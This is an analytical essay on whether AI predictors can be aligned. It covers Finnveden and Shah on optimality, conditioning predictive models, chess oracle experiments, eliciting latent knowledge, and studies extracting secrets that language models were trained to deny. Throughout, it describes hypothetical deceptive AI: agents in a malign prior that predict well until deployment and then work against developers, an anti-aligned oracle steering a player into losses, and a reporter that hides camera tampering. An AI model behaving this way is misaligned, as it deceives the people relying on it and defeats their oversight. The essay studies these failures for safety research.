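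This leaves open whether they should all pass or all fail. Finnveden argued that they should pass, because Bayesian inference on a universal prior isn't the same as optimal prediction. Different universal priors give different predictions, so some must do better than others on the questions a model faces. He used Hubinger's definition of optimal performance from *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, under which a model must have the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, including after deployment. A prior full of hostile agents fails this test as soon as the agents distort a prediction. A model that answers every science question correctly can't work against us, because changing any answer would make that answer wrong.

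Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, but the weather model has an internal goal of getting the farmer to leave her cut hay in the field, so it gives her a forecast of 0.2. This raises its average squared error by $(0.2 - 0.7)^2 = 0.25$. The model is no longer optimal, so Hubinger's test doesn't cover it.

This is little help to the farmer, because one lie of this size, spread over 10,000 forecasts, raises the average loss by only 0.000025. If the lie comes after deployment, it won't appear in the training or validation data. Finnveden acknowledged that it is really hard to tell whether a model is optimal, since hostile agents can do well on all the data the developers check and give up accuracy only afterwards. He thought this was a reason to classify the malign prior as an inner alignment problem. It closely resembles the worry that training will produce a power-seeking model that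 behaves well until deployment. In both cases, the inductive bias favours an agent that predicts the training data correctly in order to survive and acts against its developers later.

Hubinger's terminology supports this classification. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he held that deception is never an outer alignment problem, and the agents in Christiano's argument are deceptive. But he wrote the survey earlier, and there he assessed microscope AI at "minimal loss" without saying which data the loss was minimal on. His verdict was reasonable if he meant the best a predictor could do with finite training data, though it doesn't fit the definition he gave later.

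Finnveden's argument works only where each question has a single best answer. A forecast under a proper scoring rule has one, and so does a prediction of Hugh's next word if we know how likely he is to use each word. But a STEM AI might get the maximum score for any valid proof, or for any molecule that binds to a given protein. It could then choose among thousands of perfect answers, and might pick a molecule that also does something its users wouldn't like. Strictly speaking, such a model is solving problems rather than predicting, which may be why Hubinger brought up instrumental goals instead of the universal prior. Finnveden made an exception for predictions that can affect their own truth, where he wasn't confident that the optimum would be aligned.

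### Shah's argument from infinite data

Shah agreed with Finnveden about the malign prior but thought there was a simpler argument. Bayesian inference on the universal prior is a way of learning, whereas outer alignment at optimum concerns the end point, which one could take to be the limit of infinite data. In that limit, the predictions aren't malign in the usual sense, whatever programming language the prior uses.

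The reason is easiest to see when the data come from a fixed program of $k$ bits. At each step, the predictor chooses the digit predicted by the programs with more of the remaining weight. Whenever it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have failed and drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so at most $2^{-m}$ is left after $m$ mistakes. The true program has weight $2^{-k}$ and never drops out. Therefore $2^{-k} \le 2^{-m}$, so the predictor makes at most $k$ mistakes, however long it runs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites the general result, which limits the number of wrong predictions on such a sequence to a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it.

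The hostile agents can therefore cause only a finite number of errors. But if Xu was right that the relevant programs are at least a million bytes long, the bound is at least eight million errors, and it doesn't restrict when the errors happen or how much damage each one does. Shah recognised this, saying that people worry because the agents might "take over" after a finite amount of data, in which case it no longer matters what would have happened in the limit.

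Shah still expected STEM AI and microscope AI to fail Hubinger's test because of instrumental goals. If the loss function amounts to "do the best possible science", he argued, the optimal system takes over the world to get more computers and laboratories. Finnveden thought this was true of some training set-ups but not of those like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He proposed calling a model optimal if it correctly predicts everything it is asked to, rather than if it has the lowest total loss over the whole history of the world.

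To illustrate the difference, he imagined a string of text that would drive GPT-3's researchers mad and make them hand over control of the world. A model with the lowest total loss might print the string so that it could give itself easy questions from then on. The string isn't the correct continuation, though, so a model that gets every word right can't print it. Shah accepted that safe set-ups of this kind probably exist but doubted that they were feasible, because they seemed to give up many of the benefits of a powerful AI.

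### Whether the definition was changed to suit the conclusion

A commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* found the whole argument unsatisfying. For a model of internet text, one can define the right answer to a new prompt by updating a universal prior on the training data. Finnveden had rejected this definition because the malign prior would then make almost nothing outer aligned. The commenter replied that the malign-prior argument was meant to show this, and that Finnveden seemed to have replaced a definition that made outer alignment too hard with an easier one.

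Finnveden said he was mostly clarifying terminology, but denied that the definition was new. Hubinger's requirement concerns what the model encounters in the real world, not how well it performs across every world consistent with its training data. The commenter thought this assumed, without saying so, that the real world isn't a simulation.

The assumption matters because a predictor in the real world might assign a high probability to being in a simulation. It would then predict what the simulation's controllers will show it next, and real people would act on those predictions. This would give the controllers influence over the real world even if they exist only as a hypothesis in the predictor's calculations. To rule this out, Finnveden wanted an optimal predictor to act as if it weren't in a simulation whenever it in fact isn't. The commenter objected that a predictor can't determine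 whether it is in a simulation, so it can satisfy the requirement only by always assuming that it isn't. The commenter saw this as a defect, thinking we shouldn't make an AI assume things that might be false.

Finnveden replied that if our world is a simulation with hostile controllers, an AI that predicts it accurately isn't making a mistake, and the controllers could do what they liked to us anyway. He added that with infinite data, a predictor would eventually see any interference by simulators, and that a simulation without interference is the same as the real world for the predictor's purposes. He also argued that the requirement doesn't prevent an AI from taking seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. He assigns that possibility a decent probability himself, so a perfect imitation of him would too.

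The commenter agreed to follow the majority's usage but still thought Finnveden was changing the definition. The commenter also said that calling something an inner alignment problem is no evidence that it isn't also an outer one. Finnveden seems to be right about what Hubinger's definition says. An optimal predictor gets the answers right by stipulation, and stipulating that it knows whether it is in a simulation is no odder than stipulating that it knows tomorrow's weather. But the commenter was right that we can't build such a predictor just by defining it. Finnveden conceded that in practice nobody can guarantee the data needed to settle the matter, and he called the dispute largely semantic.

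### If prediction is outer aligned, what remains

Another commenter called Finnveden's claim "technically true" but thought it was nearly empty. If the objective is to be right about everything the model will meet after deployment, prediction is outer aligned, but developers don't have that future data and must train on past data instead. Inner alignment then becomes the whole problem of predicting the future correctly. Developers who could solve that problem could also foresee that a model was going to turn on them and penalise it in advance. The commenter also doubted that prediction is a well-defined target until someone specifies a prior.

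*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* generalises the point with a short proof. If a training process produces a hostile policy, either the policy is optimal for the objective, which is an outer alignment failure, or it isn't, and the process failed to optimise fully. Given outer alignment, every inner alignment failure is therefore a case of imperfect optimisation. But the proof defines the optimum over the training distribution. A weather model that is flawless on every kind of day in training counts as optimal even if it gives deceptive forecasts on a kind of day it first encounters in deployment, so the deception counts as an outer failure. Under Hubinger's later definition it is an inner failure, though the classification doesn't change the danger to the farmer.

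Finnveden's classification does have some practical use. It suggests that developers worried about malign priors shouldn't expect to fix the problem by changing the target, and that imitating humans offers no special protection. Hubinger's remedy for microscope AI was already an inner alignment technique, since he hoped to use transparency tools to catch any hostile optimisation during training.

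The argument doesn't show that perfect prediction is safe for every target. A perfect predictor of the Hugh who wants the bridge contract can't add a purpose of its own, but its predictions reproduce his. The commenter who called the claim technically true similarly said that a perfect predictor isn't aligned in the sense of carrying forward human values but could be "non-malign".

By the time of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger's definitions may have required only this. He defined an agent as intent aligned if the best policy for the goal it appears to pursue takes no action that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. That is close to harmlessness and much weaker than what Christiano meant by the term. One reader of the post pointed out that a model could meet the standard of optimal performance by memorising the answers to every question it would ever receive,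 which doesn't seem like intent alignment. A printed table of next year's weather would be a perfect predictor in this sense. The farmer could safely rely on it, but it isn't trying to help her, so Dai's question remains unanswered.

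## The view that a predictor can be safe but not aligned

Shah thought people could rely on many predictors as they would on the printed weather table, and should call them safe rather than aligned. In the discussion of *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, he described two ways to get a safe AI system. Developers can design its output channels so that it has no harmful actions or plans available, or they can build a system that won't take harmful actions even though they are available. Similarly, a bank can leave its takings with a coin-counting machine because the machine can only count coins, but a clerk who has the key to the safe must be honest.

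Shah wanted to keep the word "aligned" for cases like the clerk's. He thought it was meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned if it has no harmful action available to it. He had earlier said something similar about programs that recognise handwritten digits, which are useful but which nobody can sensibly describe as trying to help.

### The image-classifier test

Finnveden offered the image classifier, which gives a photograph a label such as "dog", as an easy case. He thought it natural to call a classifier optimal when it always gives the true label, and he doubted that such a model would have goals that conflict with people's interests. He therefore counted its loss as outer aligned at optimum.

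Shah asked whether the loss would still be outer aligned if the developer swapped all the dog and cat labels in the data. A model with the lowest possible loss would then call every dog a cat. Shah also asked the same question about a developer who labels humans as gorillas.

If the answer is yes in both cases, a loss can be outer aligned whatever the labels are, and Shah thought this showed why the concept seemed meaningless here. If the answer is no in both cases because better labels exist, the original loss fails too, since someone could also improve on the original categories. If Finnveden accepted one change and rejected the other, Shah would have no idea what he meant by "outer aligned at optimum".

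Finnveden replied that the bad classifier is aligned but less competitive in performance than a good one. He added that he had some sympathy for the view that discussing a classifier's alignment makes no sense. His reply fits his own criterion, since swapping two labels doesn't let an optimal model work against people.

But if this reply is right, the concept of outer alignment has little use. The classifier with swapped labels is perfect by the standard of its loss, so the fault lies in the loss rather than in the classifier's competence. Hubinger introduced the term to describe faults of this kind. Finnveden would also have to call the weather office's yes-or-no scoring rule aligned but less useful, even though it fails the farmer.

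Shah's position is more consistent, because he doesn't call a system "aligned" if it behaves well only because it has no alternative. Someone could answer his argument by treating outer alignment as a matter of degree, so that the original labels are good enough and the changed ones aren't. "Outer alignment" would then mean how well the labels suit the user, which we can already call usefulness.

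Shah later softened his view a little. He felt better about calling a loss aligned at optimum if the best policy ignores long-term consequences and the loss also rewards what the designers built the system to do. The swapped labels fail this second condition. He still thought such a system would be harmless only because of its short horizon, and he didn't expect the approach to work more generally.

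Shah's own position is also difficult to apply, because very few systems have literally no harmful action available. He raised the extreme case of a truly optimal classifier, which might foresee how the tiny effects of each label would spread through the world and choose labels that let it take over. More ordinarily, the harm a label can do depends on what people connect it to. Mislabeling a person as a gorilla insults her if it happens in a holiday album, but could kill her if it happens in a car that brakes only for people. The classifier may be identical in both cases, so we can't tell whether it is safe by examining it alone.

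### Boxing, and avoiding the problem

Christiano made a similar distinction when he defined alignment. He used the term for preventing an AI system from having different preferences from its operator. He didn't count coping with the difference by putting the system in a very secure box, where it can't cause trouble. This was partly a choice about words. When researchers discussed the term in 2017, one compromise definition covered both giving a system the right incentives and limiting the damage if it has the wrong ones. A predictor confined to harmless outputs would count as a success for alignment research under that definition, but as a different kind of success under Christiano's.

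The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which discusses superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. He wants people to get the main benefits of such AI without losing control to systems that seek power against the intentions of their designers and users. In his terms, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve this and also build superintelligent agents whose main abilities they can safely use. They avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle the problem if they build the agents and stay in control, but can safely use them only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive conditions.

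People can avoid the alignment problem without necessarily giving up the benefits, and Carlsmith lists AI that isn't an agent as one alternative. A very capable predictor might be this kind of AI, in which case its users would have avoided the problem without aligning anything. But if the predictor turned out to be a superintelligent agent that its developers had confined to answering questions, they would at best be handling the problem. Which case applies depends on whether training has given the predictor aims of its own.

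Carlsmith doesn't treat avoidance as second best, but he concentrates on solving the problem because he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if it would be better not to. A safe predictor can't prevent that by itself, but it could still be very valuable if it helped with what Carlsmith cares about most, which is getting through the arrival of advanced AI, and in particular making the next generation of systems safe. Alignment research is therefore one obvious use for it.

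### Judging the question as well as the predictor

If a predictor has no motives to judge, people who want to use it safely have to consider what they ask it and what they do with the answers. Finnveden suggested something like this for microscope AI. Hubinger's definition concerns only a model's inputs and outputs, but users of microscope AI are interested in the model's internal structure. Finnveden thought one option was to apply the definition to the whole system, including the humans trying to make the predictions.

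Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of approach for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They asked what people could safely do with a powerful predictor if they couldn't access its hidden knowledge. They assumed that the model really is a predictor of the world, while acknowledging that it might instead be a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power. This assumption is essential because, in their view, we can't safely do anything with a model if we know only that it was trained to predict, since it could behave in any way at all on unfamiliar inputs.

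To condition a predictor is to give it an observation and ask what else it would expect to observe. A prompt does this for a language model. If $o$ is the prompt, $c$ is a possible continuation and $w$ ranges over the possible states of the world, then

$$P(c \mid o) = \sum_w P(w \mid o)\,P(c \mid w, o).$$

The first factor is how likely each state of the world is, given that this prompt exists. The second is how likely the continuation would be in that state. A good predictor must therefore consider who might have written the prompt and why, even though the user typed it herself. Hubinger and his co-authors offered this as a way to think about predictors and didn't expect a language model to literally perform this calculation.

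Conditioning can have implications that the user didn't intend. If a predictor learns that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it should infer that the treasure is already there today. The paper also gives the example of a prompt stating that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake. The better-informed model could then describe a disaster to a user who only wanted to read about the move.

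Users also can't condition on facts directly, only on observations. Someone who wants an article from the *New York Times* can type the newspaper's name at the top, but other people type that name too. Training data that includes web addresses would allow a more precise request, though an address can also be false. The programmer with the careless file could likewise add a note stating that experts had reviewed the code and found no faults, but this would help only if good code usually follows such notes in the training data.

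How people use an accurate answer also matters. Suppose a government uses a predictor to forecast how happy people will look on camera under each policy, and always chooses the policy with the best forecast. The chosen policy could make people look happy on camera without making them happy. Hubinger and colleagues thought this kind of direct planning would require some access to the predictor's hidden knowledge, so they looked for safer uses.

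### A paper from the future

Suppose a researcher asks a predictor for an alignment paper published in 2035 that solves a problem nobody can solve today. Suppose also that the predictor predicts 1,000 papers on the subject that year, 900 by humans and 100 by AI systems, and that one of the human papers and 20 of the AI papers will contain what looks like a solution. If the researcher had asked for any paper on the subject, the chance of getting one by an AI would have been 10%. Because she asked for a solution, the chance is 20 in 21, or about 95%. If half of those 20 AI papers are by unsafe AIs, there is a nearly 50% chance that she will get a prediction of what an unsafe AI would write.

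A paper written by a malign AI might contain a subtle flaw that would make the next generation of AI systems easier for that AI to control. An accurate predictor would reproduce the flaw without any hostile purpose. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as the main danger of using predictors, because users might not realise that the model was predicting another AI. They compared it to trusting a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, which we probably shouldn't do even though the person isn't superintelligent.

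Their general remedy was to condition the model so that it predicts humans. In the sequence of posts based on the paper, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues said the most promising target was humans doing complex tasks in the absence of AIs, either now or in the future. For instance, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later, and the model would have to predict the work done in between. Such a predictor could in principle give its users the product of a very long research effort.

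Asking for an older paper can make an AI author less likely, but this works less well for harder problems. Suppose the predictor estimates that 100 in a million documents dated 2019 are AI writing with a false date. As before, one in five of the AI documents and about one in 900 of the human ones seem to solve the problem. That makes 20 AI solutions and about 1,100 human ones, so the chance of getting an AI's work falls below 2%. But if the problem is so hard that only one human document in a million would solve it, there are 20 AI solutions for each human one, and the chance returns to about 95%.

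With these figures, conditioning works best when a human could plausibly have written the answer. The paper similarly limits its claim, calling conditioning the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman" abilities from language models. When the request is for text from the future, it also isn't clear that a model trained on past text will predict it correctly.

Language models now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step is a new prediction, so getting the prompt right once is not enough. To trust the result, users need to know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting at every step. Hubinger and colleagues also required the model to have a fixed, physical conception of how its data are collected. They hoped transparency tools would help confirm that the model was a predictor.

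They called the problem of using such a predictor safely "outer alignment", though they noted that "training goal alignment" would be technically correct. This differs considerably from Hubinger's 2020 definition, which judged a loss function by its optimal models. Even with a faultless loss and a perfectly accurate model, the researcher could still receive the unsafe AI's paper. Two prompts to the same model can differ greatly in danger, and a test of the loss function alone can't distinguish between them. In Shah's usage, it would be simpler to say that one way of using the predictor is safe and the other isn't.

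### When the asker's goal is known

Asking whether an AI chess adviser is aligned can have a clear meaning even if the adviser can only suggest moves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) describes two such advisers, both far better at chess than the player they advise. The friendly oracle's goal is always for her to win, while the "anti-aligned" oracle's goal is always for her to lose. On Shah's view, the question should be meaningless for these advisers, because they seem about as harmless as an AI system can be.

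The player receives one of the two oracles at random. She knows the odds but not which oracle she has, and the odds are bad enough that she would do better to ignore every suggestion than to follow them all. The anti-aligned oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, because she would stop listening. It has to lead her into positions where a losing move looks good. The friendly oracle also has a difficult task, because the best move may look strange to her and the other oracle could say anything the friendly one says in its own favour.

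The paper proposes training both oracles by self-play, the method that the AI company DeepMind used for its chess program AlphaZero. An AI would take the player's role at first, because training would need millions of games. It would choose a move before receiving advice and could then keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed its choice. Researchers would also measure how likely the oracle had to be friendly before the player stopped ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20%. The paper does not report any games.

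Christiano's definition applies easily here. $H$ is the player, and she wants to win. The two oracles may be equally skilled and may even suggest the same move, but they are trying to achieve different results. This seems to show that an adviser can be aligned or misaligned even if the worst it can do is lose someone a game. Shah could reply that a losing move is the harmful action here, and that the friendly oracle is like the honest clerk on a smaller scale. That reply is reasonable, but it means we can't say which actions are harmful until we know what the asker wants.

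The player can know what "aligned" means without knowing which oracle she has. The authors illustrated this with a game in which she opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. Suppose there are 1,000 doors, with £100 behind one, £10 behind another and nothing behind the rest. A friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly by sending her to the £100 first. The anti-aligned oracle wouldn't copy this, because it would give her £100 just to keep her from winning £10.

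Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap that costs her £1,000 if she opens it second. The anti-aligned oracle now benefits from giving her the £100 and then sending her to the trap. If both oracles would begin with the £100, her first win is no evidence of which one she has, and she should follow the second suggestion only if she was already about 99% sure that the oracle was friendly. The same applies to any adviser with a good record on small matters when a later question has much more at stake.

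These oracles are rewarded for the result of the game rather than the accuracy of a forecast, so they aren't predictors. A chess predictor might instead give the chances of a win, a draw and a loss after each possible move. A player who wants to win can choose the move with the highest chance of winning, and the predictor will help her about as much as a friendly oracle would. But it would have to predict games between real people because, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, two positions can both be drawn with perfect play while one is much harder for a human opponent to draw.

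The two kinds of adviser come apart when the goal is uncertain. Suppose the player has these two moves available:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Bishop | 20% | 75% | 5% |

A friendly oracle whose goal is for the chess player to win will suggest the rook move. But if this is the last round of a tournament and a draw would give her the title, she should move the bishop, which gives her a 95% chance of the title instead of 60%. The oracle is then aligned with winning the game but not with her. The predictor's figures are equally correct for either goal, and a father who wanted to lose to his daughter could use them too, by looking at the chances of losing.

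When a question is more important, the asker often can't say which column she needs. Miller and colleagues gave "How do we cure cancer?" as an example of what people might ask a powerful oracle. Someone who asks this also cares about side effects, cost and many other things she hasn't mentioned, and she may not have decided how to weigh them. Miller and colleagues suggested experiments with oracles whose goals only partly conflict with the player's, such as one whose only goal is to have the opponent's queen captured, but the player's own goal would still be known in those experiments. An adviser aligned with someone whose goal isn't known would have to try to find out what she wants, as Christiano's assistant might by asking about the fruit, and a loss that scores only accuracy doesn't reward asking.

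## The view that an aligned predictor is an honest one

A system that answers questions may be unable to find out what the asker wants, but it can still tell her what it knows. Perhaps that is all "trying to do what we want" requires of such a system. The chess player choosing between the rook and the bishop would then have an aligned adviser if it gave her its real estimates of her chances of a win, a draw and a loss, whatever result she was hoping for.

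On this view, the weather model that computes a 70% chance of rain but reports 20% to the farmer is misaligned, because its answer differs from its own estimate. A poor model that computes 20% and reports 20% is honest but bad at forecasting. Christiano's definition likewise does not count mistakes as misalignment.

The ordinary weather model outputs only its estimate. A more capable predictor may work out a lot that never appears in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this latent knowledge and asks how to train a model to report it.

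### The guarded diamond

Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system operates it for her. The system contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

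People can't follow most of these sequences, so they have to judge them by the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops the robber. The predictor is still correct, because it predicts that the camera will show a diamond and the camera does. Christiano and colleagues argued that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the real room.

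The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's computation about what is happening to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't follow.

To show how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

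One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts the result into the human's terms. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to the question about the pedestal differ in only one of these cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
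|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber fakes the picture and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

### Why the loss cannot separate the two reporters

A proper scoring rule can reward honesty only on questions whose answers somebody eventually learns. The SmartVault's prediction loss compares predicted footage with real footage, not with either reporter's answers, so it is the same whichever reporter the developers attach.

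The reporter has its own loss, which compares its answers with human labels. Let $z$ be everything the predictor has computed, $v$ the predicted footage, $a$ the actions and $q$ the question. The direct translator computes $T(z, q)$ and the human simulator computes $H(v, a, q)$. The labelers see only the footage and the actions, so each label is also $H(v, a, q)$. If the labelers are always right in training, $T = H$ on every training case and the two reporters have the same loss.

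If labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better in training than the direct translator. Suppose the labellers are fooled on 20 of 10,000 training questions. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 9,980 because it answers those 20 questions correctly. Removing the 20 questions would only make the two scores equal.

Christiano and colleagues tried to break the tie with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The builder might ask the person operating the vault to write the labels. If she knows a hundred weaknesses in the camera and exploits one that an observer wouldn't think of, she can still label the tampering correctly. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a very careful observer who checks for all hundred. This reporter matches her labels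 but misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

The builder can also penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes between worlds that look identical on camera. But a dishonest reporter can get the same reward by adding random variation to its answers.

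Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of the problem. They defined a truthful answer as one that is correct, and an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. If $Y$ is the variable in question, $o$ is what the system observes and $P_A$ gives its own probabilities, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } y'.$$

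Rewarding answers that a checker marks as true may not produce an honest system, even though a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. If the checker makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will be dishonest and will give the answers the checker expects. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero and the developers mark answers against that gauge. A system that has learned of the fault loses marks for reporting its real estimate of the wind.

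If the checker is perfect in training but would make mistakes in some other situation, training may still produce a system that simulates the checker. The title calls this an impossibility, but the theorem covers only training methods that don't favour one fully capable system over another. It shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, though it may still produce an honest system. A method that examines the model's internals, or a helpful inductive bias, might favour the honest system. Friedl and colleagues added that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as the proposed "Scientist AI".

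Their definition of honesty has the same fault as the weather office's yes-or-no scoring rule. It counts "dry" as honest whenever the system puts the chance of rain below 50%. To get the system's full estimate, the farmer has to ask for the probability.

### When the predictor's concepts differ from ours

A predictor might not represent diamonds or robbers at all. Christiano and colleagues called this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. They were most worried about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the predictor's internal variables as concepts. In that case it isn't obvious what it would mean to report those variables faithfully.

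In their problem statement, they dealt with this by requiring only that a model not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another available answer. They limited the requirement to questions that already mean something to the asker and would have a clear answer if she understood what had happened, so the model doesn't have to teach her its concepts.

For example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields and have no notion of a lasting object. If someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, it should still ordinarily say yes, because her idea of "the same chair" explains why the chair looks the same now as it did then. If somebody has replaced the chair with a carefully chosen copy, "yes" is clearly wrong, because the chair looks the same for a different reason.

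Christiano and colleagues also considered people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the usual way, they intuitively wanted the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, they wanted it to say that miasma wasn't the cause. They admitted that the boundaries are fuzzy and didn't think a case like this could count against a training method.

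This seems reasonable for the chair but odd for the miasma. The AI doesn't believe in miasma, so when it says that miasma was present, it is choosing the sentence that will best serve someone with a mistaken theory rather than reporting its own belief in the ordinary sense. A human doctor would probably be more honest if she explained that miasma doesn't exist. Friedl and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables.

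### A definition based on behaviour

A language model usually has no separate reporter, because it answers questions in the same kind of text it learned to predict. It may therefore output a denial that contradicts its own knowledge if a denial is the more likely continuation. A LessWrong review of a paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues gives the extreme example of an AI that writes in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish.

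In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for models like this while studying Codex, an early OpenAI model that learned to continue code from GitHub. They thought it unclear whether such a model has intentions, so they looked for something they could measure. They called a model intent-misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where users want A from those where they want B.

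They counted a model as capable of a task if someone could get it to do the task by changing the prompt, training it on a relatively small amount of extra data, or altering its internals. They also counted it as capable if it succeeded at another task that required the first. Their definition of misalignment gives only sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

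Their experiment was similar to the case of the programmer with the carelessly written file. They used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and tests for checking a solution. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count off by one. Before each test problem, Codex saw three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. Some prompts also contained an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

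Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't remove the gap. Since the same model did better after correct examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it could have written better code and was misaligned.

This conclusion depends on two judgments that the experiment didn't test. Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction, which they needed to claim that it could tell the cases apart. They also thought that any confusion caused by the buggy examples was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of bad code. Developers no longer rely on prediction alone to train coding assistants, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show how a better predictor can be less helpful.

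The definition also conflicts with Finnveden's view that prediction is outer aligned. A perfect predictor of public code would have the lowest possible loss and still be misaligned by Chen and colleagues' test. The weather model doesn't count as misaligned by that test, because it can't distinguish the farmer from the concert promoter.

The test covers more than honesty, because a model can fail it by writing buggy code, which isn't a false statement. Honesty is the special case where A is the answer the model believes and the user wants to hear that answer. In that case, the researchers need evidence of the model's beliefs beyond its own answers.

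### Recovering what models know but do not say

One source of evidence is the model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, usually found the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially when they read the middle layers.

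Those researchers had created the errors themselves. *Inside-Out* (2025) looked for a similar gap in ordinary factual knowledge, using three models and four types of fact. In all 12 combinations, models scored higher for knowledge when measured by their internal states than by any method based on their outputs. The average gap was 57% for Gemma, a model from Google, and 14% for Llama, a model from Meta. Asking a model whether a given answer was true revealed more than the other output-based methods, so anyone who asked in the right way could get some of this knowledge.

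*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) goes further and concludes, for the judgments it examined, "The knowledge is not hidden." The study traced each judgment from the model's internal state to its answer, across 120 experimental configurations with five models from three families, and found that the judgment was lost at the last step. It connects this loss to known biases in prompted classification, where a model tends to favour some answer labels over others. A model with such a bias is like a thermometer with the wrong numbers painted on it. It isn't concealing anything, and adjusting how people read its output might be enough to correct the error.

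In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model learned from 500 questions to answer as if the user were a woman (or a man, in another version) but to say that it didn't know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word, and a third followed an encoded instruction that it refused to reveal. The researchers then had a smaller language model guess each secret.

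The most effective methods had the model continue a reply that someone had started for it, or write the user's side of the conversation. The guesser then succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and encoded-instruction models, but less often with the secret-word model. Reading the model's internal states also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explained that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not show up in its internal states then.

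These secrets were fairly easy to guess, because the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for and, with gender, had only two options. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledged that an ordinary conversation of several turns might have uncovered the secrets too. In an earlier draft, reading the internal states had looked unrealistically effective because training on such narrow data had left obvious traces. They fixed this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training data.

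Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models that nobody had trained for the experiment. These Qwen3 models, developed in China, often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects, kept the 100 that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for testing. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked with another model.

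The researchers got true answers most reliably by having the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, or training it further on honest answers about unrelated subjects. No method removed all the falsehoods. When asked to judge whether its own answers were false, the censored model did almost as well as an uncensored model.

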